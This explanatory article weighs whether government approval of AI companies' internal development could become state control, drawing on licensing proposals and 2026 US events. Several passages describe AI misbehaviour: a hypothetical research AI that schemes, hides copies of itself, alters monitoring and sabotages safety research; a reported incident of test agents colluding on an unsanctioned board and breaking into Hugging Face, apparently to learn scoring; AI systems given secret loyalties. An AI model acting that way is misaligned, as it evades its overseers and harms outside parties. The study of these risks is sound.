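# Government approval of internal AI development and the risk of state control

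## What is government approval of internal AI work, and why do some people want it?

Government approval of internal AI development is a proposed form of regulation that would legally require AI companies to get a public authority's permission before starting or continuing some of the work they do out of public view: training a new model, using a model they have not released, or letting AI systems carry out AI research. Regulators of most products step in when a company wants to sell something, whereas this approval power would cover work inside the company before anything is sold. It would apply to only a handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

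Supporters of government approval argue that the most capable systems exist inside companies before anywhere else, so a check at release comes too late. Critics worry that a government able to forbid a company's research could also demand things in exchange for permission. It could then come to decide what the company builds and for whom, or take over the company. A person could hold both views without contradiction. Most of the evidence on either view comes from the United States, because most of the companies and proposals are American.

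### What happens before a release

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A training run is the computation that produces or substantially changes a model. For a frontier model, this takes months and uses a large part of a company's computing power. When the run ends, the company's staff can start using the model long before any customer does. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization". The paper comes from Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour.

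AI companies sometimes have a model for months before the public does. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it, and during that time outsiders could examine it only if OpenAI let them. The gap was longer for Voice Engine, a speech model that OpenAI finished in late 2022 and made available in early 2024. An Anthropic employee told a journalist that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, half a year before ChatGPT came out.

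Research automation is the use of AI systems to do AI research and engineering, including writing training code, preparing data, and proposing and running experiments. It turns internal deployment into a loop in which the company puts a finished model to work alongside its researchers, gets a better model sooner than it otherwise would have, and then uses the better model in its place.

A regulator could require permission at any point in this loop, but some points are easier for an outsider to see than others. A large training run needs a data centre full of advanced chips, while using a finished model for the company's own research may need little more than a change in who has access to it.

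### From notice to ownership

Governments can involve themselves in this work to very different degrees, and arguments about "oversight" often slide from one degree to another.

| Degree | What the government can do | Who chooses the company's projects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Notice | Learn from the company about a training run or an internal use | The company |
| Inspection | Examine models, records and data centres, directly or through auditors | The company |
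| Stop order | Halt an activity that needed no prior permission | The company, until an order arrives |
| Prior approval | Refuse permission, so that the activity cannot begin or continue | The company proposes and the government can refuse |
| Direction of the work | Settle what the company builds, for whom and on what terms | The government |
| Ownership | Hold the company or its key assets | The government, if it uses its rights as owner |

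A stop order and a prior approval requirement can both end a project, but they differ in what happens when the government does nothing. Anthropic shared a draft federal bill with members of Congress that relies on stop orders. According to *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, the Commerce Department could block a model only by asking a federal judge to halt it. If the department did nothing, the company could continue. Under prior approval, the company would have to wait for an answer, so an agency could stop the work without giving a reason by never responding to the application.

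Prior approval of AI work turns from regulation into state control when the government uses it to direct the work. State control means a government's ability to decide what a company builds, for whom and on what terms, whoever owns the company. An agency that refuses a training run because the company's security falls below a published standard is still regulating, however much the refusal costs. If the agency instead grants permission on condition that the company serve a particular customer or drop a particular product, it has begun to direct the work, even if the statute calls its decision a safety approval. The distinction therefore depends more on the grounds and conditions of each decision than on what the law calls the power.

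Government approval of a company's projects is separate from government ownership of the company. In nationalization, the government takes ownership of a company or its key assets. In soft nationalization, it gradually gains control through regulation, contracts and other means, without taking ownership. A company could then lose the freedom to choose its own projects while its shareholders kept all their shares.

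"State control" is a clearer name for this danger than "state capture", which usually means that private interests bend the state's laws and agencies to their own ends. The worry about approval powers is the opposite, that the state could take control of the companies.

### The case for reaching inside companies

Stix and colleagues first argue that AI companies have incentives to keep some systems in-house. AI researchers are these companies' scarcest labour, so a system that could do a researcher's job might be worth more to its developer if used internally than if sold. Keeping it in-house also denies it to competitors. Safe Superintelligence says it will have one goal and one product, and Stix and colleagues infer that the company will very likely keep to itself every system it builds before that product.

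A company also has less reason to make an internal tool safe than a product, because customers and reputation are not at stake in the same way. Researchers routinely experiment with "helpful-only" models, which comply with every request, including harmful ones, so companies don't release them to the public. An internal system may also have permissions that no customer's copy has, such as permission to read the company's code, run experiments on its computing clusters or change the training of its own successor. Stix and colleagues admit that they are largely inferring this, since there is no public evidence of what permissions companies grant. That lack of evidence is a good argument for disclosure but a weaker one for any particular remedy, because nobody outside the companies can say how large the problem is.

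They then describe two scenarios. In one, the company loses control of the system. This begins with misalignment, where a system's goals differ from those its developers intended, and gets worse with scheming, where the system pursues those goals covertly and strategically. Suppose a company gives a capable system the open-ended task of improving AI research. The system cuts the cost of training by two thirds, so the company gives it more resources and autonomy. Then it runs into obstacles such as lengthy ethics reviews, legal objections and staff who try to change its goal. Each time it works around a rule or secures extra computing power, its research goes better, and the training process rewards the behaviour that led to the improvement. Eventually the system may be hiding copies of itself, altering the monitoring tools or sabotaging the safety research that could have exposed it. By the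 time anyone notices, its copies are working throughout the company.

All of this is conjecture about future systems, based on laboratory experiments in which existing models schemed, though incompetently, and on the lack of any robust method for preventing misalignment.

In the other scenario, the system does what its users want, but they use it to cause harm. Progress from better software needs no new data centres, so it produces none of the outward signs that observers now look for. A company, or a small group within it, could acquire the equivalent of a vast expert workforce before any regulator knew. At the extreme, an executive and a few trusted researchers with unrestricted access might use the system to seize power from an elected government, without the many collaborators that coups have usually needed.

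The second scenario is an awkward argument for more government power, because unchecked command of such a system is dangerous in an official's hands if it is dangerous in an executive's. Stix and colleagues make a related point in a footnote, saying that companies may merge with future government projects or undergo soft nationalization, and that many of their concerns about internal deployment would remain the same.

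Stix and colleagues also use an example to illustrate the speed. Suppose algorithmic efficiency, which measures how little computation a given level of performance requires, improves threefold each year, so that E(t) = E₀ × 3^t after t years. If an AI system joins the research and raises the yearly improvement to ninefold, then E(t) = E₀ × 9^t. Solving 9^t = 3 gives t = 0.5, so a year of progress takes six months. They call this a tripling of the rate of progress, but strictly it doubles the exponential growth rate. Tripling that rate would mean a 27-fold improvement each year, and a year of progress would take four months. In either case, the speed-up is an assumption rather than a measurement.

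Some measurements have appeared since, all from the companies. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its model Claude had written over 80 percent of the code the company merged in May, so by Anthropic's figures he was roughly right about the direction but too early on the date. Counting lines of code can overstate automation, since a human may still decide what is worth writing. In September 2026, in a post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic used a more demanding measure, the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision. It put that share at under 1 percent in February and 26 percent in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, which is a reason to be careful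 with the exact numbers and shows how much outsiders depend on a company's own account of its automation.

In July 2026 an internal system did harm an outside party. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of many AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence, when the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported in its August *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 had joined the attack, apparently mostly to find out how the test was scored. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, notes that, according to OpenAI's technical report, an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed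 role.

A rule that applied only at release would have missed that model, but prior approval might not have prevented the break-in either. The agents got out during a test, and an approval regime would require companies to run similar tests before applying for permission. To prevent the break-in, the regulator would have had to approve the test conditions, and an inspector who checked whether the agents were isolated might have been just as effective. The known damage was also limited. Baker Botts noted in November that the incidents disclosed by leading laboratories had involved no losses above $1 billion and no widespread deaths.

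The case for letting governments see companies' internal AI work is therefore stronger than the case for requiring their approval. Stix and colleagues recommend that companies test for scheming before internal use, set rules on who may use a system and for what, create two internal oversight bodies, and share key information with selected government agencies. Governments might offer energy and security help in return. These recommendations amount to notice with some voluntary inspection on the scale above, and they do not include an approval power. Prior approval is justified only if one also believes that companies will not stop themselves and that an order after the fact would arrive too late. The second belief becomes quite plausible if research automation speeds up as much as Stix and colleagues fear, but much of the disagreement is about whether it will.

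### The licensing proposals of 2023 and 2024

Proposals to license AI development came before most of this evidence. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) had 24 authors from universities, think tanks and companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. It called for standards for safe development, enough disclosure and auditing for regulators to see what was going on, and a way to make companies comply. Its options for enforcement ranged from voluntary certification, through a supervisory authority that could issue fines, to a licence required for wide deployment and possibly for development.

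Their reasons for licensing development still seem relevant. Somebody may steal or leak a model before its release. Companies use models internally and test them on a small scale before releasing them widely, which blurs the line between development and deployment. Some models may never be widely released. A development licence could require protection against theft and a risk assessment before each new training run. They cited as precedents the special certificate that experimental aircraft need in the United States and the federal programme that registers and inspects people who handle certain dangerous pathogens and toxins.

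They thought licensing made sense only for the highest-risk activities, where other approaches looked inadequate, and that its burden could have exceeded the risk from the models of 2023. They also listed ways the scheme could go wrong. Licences might concentrate power in the companies that held them, and an agency short of expertise might be captured by the industry it regulated. Regulators might also widen the definition of a dangerous capability year after year ("regulatory creep"), though a legislature could resist this by specifying in law the factors an agency must consider. The paper also warned, under the heading "Enabling abuse of government powers", that the power to constrain frontier AI had "real potential for abuse at the hand of narrow political interests", as well as by corrupt or authoritarian regimes. It asked where the authority should sit, what checks it would need and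 what minimum powers would be enough, and said these questions needed thorough treatment elsewhere.

A year later, *Certified Safe* (2024) proposed a more detailed scheme, modelled on the way the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies types of aircraft. A company planning a training run above a set amount of computation would first apply for a Training Authorization. The application would describe the model, give a timeline, estimate how the model's capabilities would grow, and verify that the agreed safety and security measures were in place. The regulator would monitor the run and, while it was under way, work with the company to draw up a list of requirements for legal deployment and a plan of experiments to show that the model met each one. The company could deploy the model only after the experiments succeeded. The first implementation challenge the paper lists is that a company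 might skip the final stage and use the model internally without permission.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) covered a wider range of government control than anyone else. Companies would begin by notifying the government of large training runs. Over time, this could become a mandatory risk assessment and then pre-approval, which regulators already require for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. Reports on data centres could grow into audits and inspections, and sharing test results could grow into a requirement for approval before release. Governments could enforce all this by denying uncooperative companies the chips they need. Belfield's most far-reaching proposal was a public-private partnership, led by the United States and its allies, that would carry out frontier training runs itself and eventually absorb the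 remaining projects.

Belfield described the path as gradual and moderate, and expected early structures to "generate their own internal incentives and pressures for closing loopholes". In Belfield's account, pre-approval does not bring about the joint project, so the line offers only limited support to critics of approval powers, who could quote it as a warning. Belfield's case for the joint project is that rising costs would put frontier training beyond all but the richest companies and states, and that a joint project would be safer and more legitimate than the alternatives.

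*Certified Safe* and Belfield both use training computation to decide which models deserve scrutiny. Such a threshold is simple, and a company knows before it starts a training run whether the run will cross it. But the threshold is poorly suited to the second scenario of Stix and colleagues. If a company's progress came mostly from an existing model improving software, the company might advance a long way between notifiable training runs. An approval power meant to cover that progress would have to apply to internal use or the research itself, so it would reach further into a company's daily work than a licence for one or two large runs a year.

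### What the law requires now

The first American reporting requirement for AI developers came from an executive order of October 2023, which covered training runs above a computing threshold. As of August 2024, no existing model had reached that threshold, according to *Certified Safe*. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. Developers must send these summaries every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. The act does not give the state the right to approve internal use.

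The law is less settled in the European Union. Andrš argues that models a company never releases may still fall under the EU's AI Act. The Act's preamble exempts a model that its developer uses for purely internal processes, as long as those processes are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A model that does much of the work of building the next commercial model arguably falls outside this exemption. Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts from the United States and the EU, and found that in most of them "deploy" could be read to cover more than public release, and that some definitions expressly included internal use. Even on the broadest reading, the AI Act does not require developers of general-purpose models to get a regulator's permission before training them or using them internally.

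The United States has moved towards government approval of AI models, but at the point of release. The federal government runs a pre-release review that is voluntary in form (Mondaq, *License To Model*), and in June 2026 it used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to two new models (National Law Review, *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*). By early December, three serious bills on frontier models were before Congress, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *The strongest AI bills yet*. One of them, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require approval before release, which in their view would formalize what the Trump administration already does. A separate bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would require government authorization before development of qualifying models begins. It was still in committee when Tom's Guide's *A new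 bill could ban powerful AI in the US* appeared.

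## How could an approval power turn into control of a company?

An agency that can forbid a company's training runs does not yet control the company, but it could gain control by trading permission for other things so often that the company began to plan its work around what officials wanted. People who worry about this describe several steps, each of which makes the next easier but not inevitable. Officials attach conditions to their approvals, inspectors learn how the research works, and the government becomes the only outsider allowed to use certain models. Over time the agency refuses permission on wider grounds, and the companies it has approved accept its direction because the agency keeps their rivals out.

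The United States has no approval power over internal AI work, so the evidence for each step is indirect. Most of it comes from 2026, when the Trump administration influenced who could use several new models.

### What a permit is worth to a company

The James Madison Institute, a think tank in Florida, argues that if the White House vets models before release, officials can extract concessions because a company cannot earn anything from a finished model until they approve it. Officials would not need to threaten anyone, because if their agency can take as long as it likes and refuse for reasons the company can't predict, the company has a strong incentive to find out what would please the officials.

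The size of the concession depends on what a refusal to cooperate would cost. A company that compares only its expected losses will accept any condition that costs it less than

(months of delay × monthly loss) + (added chance of refusal × value of the model).

Suppose, using invented figures, that a company expects a 3-month permit delay if it rejects a condition, at a loss of $2 billion a month. It also expects a 10 percent added chance of refusal, for a model worth $30 billion. The delay would cost $6 billion and the added risk $3 billion, so the company will accept any condition that costs less than $9 billion. Now suppose the law gives the agency two weeks, or about half a month, to answer and lists the only grounds for refusal, which cuts the added chance of refusal to 2 percent. The company will then accept only conditions that cost less than $1.6 billion.

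| Rules (all figures invented) | Cost of delay | Cost of added refusal risk | Most the company would concede |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No deadline, open grounds | $6 billion | $3 billion | $9 billion |
| Two-week deadline, open grounds | $1 billion | $3 billion | $4 billion |
| No deadline, closed grounds | $6 billion | $0.6 billion | $6.6 billion |
| Two-week deadline, closed grounds | $1 billion | $0.6 billion | $1.6 billion |

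With these figures, the deadline helps the company more than the closed list of grounds for refusal does. The deadline saves the company $5 billion by getting it a faster answer. The closed list lowers the risk of refusal, which would save the company more than $5 billion if the model were worth more than $62.5 billion.

The formula gives the most a company would concede. Officials might get much less, because they may themselves want the model released, and the company can sue or complain to the press. The company also has little reason to concede anything for a permit if it expects another demand to follow.

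A bigger weakness is that these safeguards block only expensive demands. Giving one agency early use of a model, or quietly turning away one customer, might cost the company $50 million, and it would agree to such a demand under any of the four sets of rules. Some of the cheapest concessions for a company could be among the most useful to a government seeking more power. A law would therefore have to forbid certain conditions of approval outright, even cheap ones.

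OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 looks like a real case of this bargaining. On 26 June 2026, the company confirmed that it would at first release the models only to a limited number of organizations vetted by the federal government. According to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI did this under pressure from the administration. OpenAI said that such a process shouldn't become the long-term default, but that complying was the best way to reach wider access.

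No statute required OpenAI to accept. The administration was relying on an executive order from earlier that month, which asked companies to give the government their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. Just Security, a law and policy journal, pointed out that the order created no mandatory licensing, and that courts would quickly block an attempt to impose it without authority from Congress. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) nevertheless described the order as an involuntary preapproval regime in practice. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published in August by the Center for American Progress, on the other side of American politics, took much the same view. Both papers are compatible with Just Security's point, because a court can't block a condition that a company has already accepted.

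The episode supports the bargaining step but complicates the case against approval statutes, because officials had leverage over OpenAI without one. A statute would add the power to issue a legally binding refusal, but it could also set a deadline and list the grounds for refusal, which the informal process seems to lack. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the administration was keeping its review framework confidential, so outsiders could not tell what standards companies had to meet. Neither the administration nor the companies had to publish the results of a review or even disclose that one had taken place. If a company can't predict how officials will apply such a framework, the "added chance of refusal" in the formula depends on what its executives fear.

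### Conditions on customers

The James Madison Institute worries that officials would begin with conditions that serve the public and then impose ones that restrict speech. It cites China, where the government has a veto over which AI products citizens can use and what content those products may produce.

In the United States, the government's conditions in 2026 extended to the choice of customers. Anthropic and OpenAI had been choosing for themselves who could use their most capable hacking models, through programmes called Project Glasswing and Daybreak. In July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that the administration had begun to decide which companies and other organisations would get the newest models. The report relied on two unnamed sources, and a White House official told CNBC that the White House does not approve private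 companies' releases.

If the report is right, the government had taken over the power to decide for whom a company builds, which is one part of state control as the previous section defined it. This was not necessarily an abuse. A model that can find and exploit software flaws is dangerous in the wrong hands, and a government may know things about a prospective customer that the company doesn't. But unless somebody independent could see the reasons for the government's choices, outsiders would struggle to distinguish a list of organizations chosen because they run hospitals or power grids from one chosen because they support the president. A company can also remain free to choose its own research when the government chooses its customers, so this evidence does not show officials directing the work itself.

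### What inspectors learn

An agency can't sensibly judge whether a training run is safe without learning a lot about it. The Ban Superintelligence Act, a bill from Senator Sanders and Representative Casar, would require companies to give the head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence complete access to their digital and physical infrastructure, according to *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026).

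Officials with that access would learn which methods worked, which experiments had failed and how far ahead one company was of another. Knowing the research plan, they could set much more precise conditions, approving some experiments and holding back others, whereas an agency that knows only the size of a training run can just approve or reject it. They could also pass what they learned to a military contractor or a government laboratory, and the company might never find out.

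More knowledge can also make the government less heavy-handed. An agency that understands little about a project may refuse everything above a crude threshold, while one that has examined the evidence can ask for a specific repair. The Cairo Review's 2026 essay *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* lists four events that could push the United States towards tighter control. One is "loss of visibility", where officials learn too late about a large training run or a jump in capability. On that view, a company that keeps inspectors out to avoid a takeover could provoke one. Inspection helps officials who already want to direct the research, but it doesn't give officials a reason to want that, so it is the weakest step in the argument that an approval power turns into control.

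### A model only the government can use

Suppose an agency decides that a new model is too dangerous to release. The company can't sell it, but the government's testers have a copy, and the military or an intelligence agency asks to use it for defence. The refusal may have been justified, but the government has become the model's only outside user and now has its own reason to keep the model from everyone else.

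A dispute over Anthropic's model Mythos in the spring of 2026 shows that officials can be tempted to limit who else uses a model in order to protect the government's own access. About 50 organizations had access to Mythos, including the National Security Agency, and Anthropic wanted to add roughly 70 more, but the White House objected. According to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*, which summarized reporting by the *Wall Street Journal*, officials believed that Anthropic was short of computing power and worried that more users could limit the government's access. In Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), Anthropic said that computing power was "not a constraint" and that it was discussing the additional users with the government.

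This example is only partial, because the government was one user among about 50, and The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* listed security as well as computing power as a reason for the objection. The restriction also didn't keep related capabilities from the public for long. In June Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of a later Mythos model, though a government export order then made it suspend access for nearly three weeks. Still, the reporting suggests that officials weighed their own convenience as customers when they decided who else could have a model. An agency that both grants permission and uses the models would face that conflict of interest in every such decision.

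### Wider grounds and protected companies

An approval law can expand by requiring permission for more projects or by giving the agency more grounds to refuse it, and critics sometimes conflate the two. The Ban Superintelligence Act would give the head of the new department wide discretion over which projects need permission, by letting them define "advanced" AI and move the threshold as the technology changed. Some of this discretion is justified, because a threshold fixed in 2026 could be useless in 2028, as methods improve and smaller training runs produce equally capable models. Wider coverage only brings more projects before the agency, whose control over each one depends on the grounds on which it can refuse permission.

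Officials can widen the grounds for refusing approval without a change in the law if the statute uses a broad phrase such as "national security" or "the public interest". The risks of biological weapons and hacking clearly fall under "national security". An official could then argue that a model's political answers affect national security, or that a company's foreign investors do, or that its refusal to sell to the military does. Accepting each argument makes the next somewhat more plausible. Anderljung and colleagues warned about a similar drift in their 2023 paper on licensing. Anthropic's draft bill is meant to prevent it by limiting the government to a few listed dangers, such as biological weapons and models that escape their developer's control, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

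Nobody outside the process can say whether the grounds widened under the American review in 2026, because the framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) wrote about it in *The Many Open Questions*. It also wasn't clear which models the framework covered. Any widening would be hard to detect if nobody knows what the grounds were at the start.

A company might cooperate to gain something as well as to avoid a loss. A large company can pay for lawyers and safety staff and wait months for an answer, while a new competitor may run out of money before it gets one. *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a conservative think tank, warns that licensing can become a barrier that protects established companies and shuts out newer ones. Established companies would lose that protection if the system ended. In the bargaining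 formula, its value adds to the cost of delay and the risk of refusal, so a company might agree to direction that it would otherwise have fought.

This step has the least evidence behind it. OpenAI objected to making the GPT-5.6 process permanent, which would be odd if the process mainly protected the company. American permits also can't keep out foreign rivals. RANE warned that the restrictions could give Chinese developers an advantage, and the Cairo Review makes a similar point about Chinese models that anyone can download and run. Companies would still have some protection inside the United States, especially in government contracts and in industries that can't use Chinese software. But a company that sells abroad might well prefer a quick decision on its permits to a protected market at home.

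### Why a gate inside the company is different

All the American examples above involve finished models and outside customers. When Anthropic suspended Fable 5, its users noticed immediately. If an agency refused permission for an internal experiment, no customer would lose a product they already used. The company might keep quiet because announcing the refusal could reveal its plans to competitors or alarm its investors.

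*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that a public release exposes a company to outside scrutiny that internal use does not. The paper argues for more government visibility, but the same lack of scrutiny would protect a regulator that misused its power, because journalists, customers and independent researchers couldn't dispute a claim that an internal model is dangerous by trying it, as they can with a public one.

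Secrecy would also be easier to defend. A published explanation of why an agency stopped an experiment might reveal a new way to improve AI systems or a weakness in the company's security. Sometimes that would be a good reason to keep the decision secret, but an official who had stopped the experiment because of a political quarrel could use it as an excuse.

The most important difference is that a decision about internal development affects what the company can build later. The same paper observes that companies' choices about internal systems shape the pace and direction of progress on the systems they later release. An agency that approved research on cyber defence and held back research on persuasion would be choosing between lines of research, perhaps for good reasons. After several years of this, the company's products would partly reflect the agency's preferences, even if the agency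 had never told it to build anything.

Delay might also matter more inside the company. In the example from Stix and colleagues, AI assistance lets a company make a year of progress in six months, so a three-month wait would lose as much progress as the company used to make in half a year. The company would also have to ask permission more often, since its internal uses change more often than it releases products. With the invented figures above, six approvals a year under the stricter rules would put up to $9.6 billion at stake, slightly more than a single approval with no safeguards. Most internal decisions would be worth less than this assumes, so the real total could be much lower, but a series of small permissions can still give officials a lot of influence.

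Officials may have less leverage over routine experiments than over releases, because internal work usually earns no revenue straight away and a company with several promising projects can switch to another while it waits for approval. This argument is weaker for a company's main training run or for a system that most of its researchers use.

### Soft nationalization

Cheng and Katzke, of the research group Convergence Analysis, base their theory of soft nationalization on national security. Private American companies are leading the development of AI, and Cheng and Katzke expect the technology to have serious military uses, including in hacking and autonomous weapons. The US government has treated military and technological superiority as a top priority for decades. They conclude that the government will use one policy after another to gain control over the companies as its security concerns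 grow.

They think a full takeover is unlikely. It would remove the competition that helped put American companies ahead. Several of the companies are also worth more than $1 trillion, so buying them would be nearly impossible. Separating an AI laboratory from the rest of a company like Google would be easier but still very disruptive, and the government could get most of what it wanted by less drastic means.

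Cheng and Katzke list thirteen groups of these levers, including inspections, security clearances for researchers, control over computing power, seats on company boards and government shareholdings. Prior approval is in the group that limits development. The mildest measure in that group is a duty to report large training runs, followed by approval of each run, a renewable licence to develop advanced AI and, at the extreme, a ban on some research.

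Approval plays a small part in Cheng and Katzke's scenarios. In one, set in late 2029, the United States learns that China has made a breakthrough in autonomous weapons. It responds with board representatives, security clearances and permits for advanced chips, but it does not require approval for training runs. In a more extreme scenario, set in 2035, the government buys a biotechnology company whose AI methods make it easy to design biological weapons. It introduces licences for similar research at the same time, so the licences can't have led to the purchase. Cheng and Katzke say that the scenarios are only illustrations, but their theory also offers little support for the claim that approval powers cause state control. In their account, a government's growing alarm leads to state control, and approval is one of many powers that an alarmed government might acquire.

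The theory is also difficult to test because, with thirteen groups of levers, almost anything a government does about AI can count as a further move towards soft nationalization. It would be fairer to also check whether the government gives up influence when circumstances or politics change.

The evidence from 2026 is mixed on whether government control can only tighten. The Cairo Review essay proposes a sequence in which the government first gains visibility, then makes some activities conditional on its permission, and then integrates companies into military and intelligence work. In this account, seizure becomes a serious option only if these measures fail or a crisis occurs. The essay argues that soft nationalization was already under way by the summer. But on 29 September the White House and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside audits, which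 the president described as self-policing. In *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring saw this as a move away from the government scrutiny that the June order had set up. This suggests that control can also loosen, but it doesn't show that the government had given up its influence, because two weeks later Conner was still describing the confidential review as a de facto licensing system.

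Cheng and Katzke also expected that the United States would avoid holding back its own companies' research unless its rivals agreed to similar limits. The interventions described above fit that expectation, since they restricted access to models and did not limit research. An approval power over internal work would be a more radical change than further limits on access.

### Could a limited power prevent a takeover?

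Governments sometimes take drastic action because they have no moderate option. If officials believed that a company was about to do something extremely dangerous, and had no legal way to examine or stop it, they might turn to emergency powers or try to seize the laboratory. A legal power to stop that project would give them a less drastic option. The Cairo Review essay takes this view and concludes that the United States and China need enough oversight and crisis management that neither comes to see seizure as its only way to stay safe.

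The essay's account of China supports the argument about ownership. The Chinese government can already influence private AI companies through registration rules, security reviews, purchasing and access to computing power. It therefore has less reason to seize them, and seizure could drive away the engineers the companies depend on. But the essay calls this arrangement "state steering" and warns that officials could steer so heavily that the companies stop innovating. The Chinese case is therefore evidence that strong regulatory powers can make nationalization less likely, but also that state control can exist without nationalization.

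Whether a limited power relieves the pressure probably depends on what officials are worried about. If they fear one dangerous experiment, the power to stop it is enough. If they fear that a rival country will get ahead, or want the military to have a model that the company won't provide, the power to refuse permission doesn't help, because it only lets them stop work, not require it. They would then either look for other powers or start demanding concessions in return for permits. The argument is therefore much stronger for a power confined to preventing accidents and misuse than for one that also serves the government's military or economic aims.

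### AI-enabled coups

Stix and colleagues worried that a company's leaders could use AI to seize power without the collaborators they would usually need. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) sets out that argument in more detail. A coup needs soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the state running, and it can fail if enough of them refuse. AI systems that could do this work would weaken that check.

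Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar identify three ways this could happen. A leader could replace staff with AI systems that are loyal to the leader instead of the law. Someone who helps build the systems could give them a secret loyalty that testers miss and that spreads as other institutions adopt them. Or a small group could have exclusive access to systems far better than anyone else's, and use them to plan, hack or develop weapons. Its leader might be a head of state, a military commander or the chief executive of an AI company.

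An approval power most directly affects exclusive access, because a government could block a model's release while continuing to use it, as with the dangerous model above. If the model had never left the company, the public might not know that the government had access to it. Approval might also expose or create secret loyalties. Inspectors might discover that a company's executives had made a system loyal to themselves, but an official with power over the permit might demand that a system be made loyal to the government.

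This forecast is about AI systems more capable and more widely used than today's. A serious practical obstacle is that a coup needs physical force as well as planning, and most countries' soldiers and police are still people who can refuse an order. The danger would grow as armed forces adopted autonomous weapons and governments came to rely on AI for administration. A coup would also require a leader willing to break the law. An approval power doesn't create such a leader, but it could give one access to better tools.

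### Companies can concentrate power too

Rejecting an approval power would leave the most capable systems under the control of a few executives. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that power can become concentrated in companies or in states, with similar results for everyone else. A company can build on its advantages in data and computing power, while a state can use AI for surveillance and automated administration. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's argument also applies to company leaders, who start closer than a government to the exclusive access they warn about. A company has a new model before anyone else does and can keep others from using it by not releasing it.

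Unlike an AI company, a state has an army, police, courts and the power to tax. A government that gained exclusive access to very capable AI would add it to the force it already controls, whereas a company would have to acquire that force or persuade the people who have it. Concentration of AI in the state therefore seems more dangerous than concentration in a company, if the systems are equally capable. In a democracy, however, voters and legislators can remove the head of government, and they have no comparable power over the head of a private company. The comparison depends a good deal on whether those checks still work.

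An approval power could also weaken companies' ability to act as a check on the government. Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Dropping a restriction like that might cost a company very little money, so the bargaining formula implies that an official could obtain such a concession even under a law with a short deadline and closed grounds, unless the law expressly prohibited it.

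Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend spreading access to capable systems among several independent parties and having more than one supplier for a government's military systems. This is also a reason to separate the power to stop a project from the right to use its results. An agency that can block a model, but can't use it or give it to another part of government, still has some leverage over the company, though it has much less to gain by keeping the model from everyone else.

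## What happened when the US government made Anthropic seek a licence in June 2026?

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to let any foreigner use its two newest models. The requirement lasted 18 days. It covered the company's own foreign employees, so it is probably the closest the United States has come to requiring government approval for work inside an AI company. The department relied on export controls, which exist to keep sensitive technology away from foreign adversaries, rather than on any law about AI.

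### From a voluntary order to a shutdown

Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for models with advanced hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models it covered. Developers could give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, and could choose those partners together with officials. The lobbying firm BGR Group, in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), noted that a May draft had allowed up to 90 days, while some industry officials wanted 14.

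The order also stated that nothing in its section on frontier models authorized mandatory licensing of their development or release. This did not rule out licensing under other laws, because another clause preserved whatever authority agencies already had under them, including the Commerce Department's authority over exports.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, before the framework existed. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests for help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, so Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for defensive work.

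Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a jailbreak, a way of getting past Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon took its concerns to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in several calls with senior officials that the jailbreak was narrow. A source familiar with the company told Fortune (2026) that officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw the model and had not mentioned a national security threat until then.

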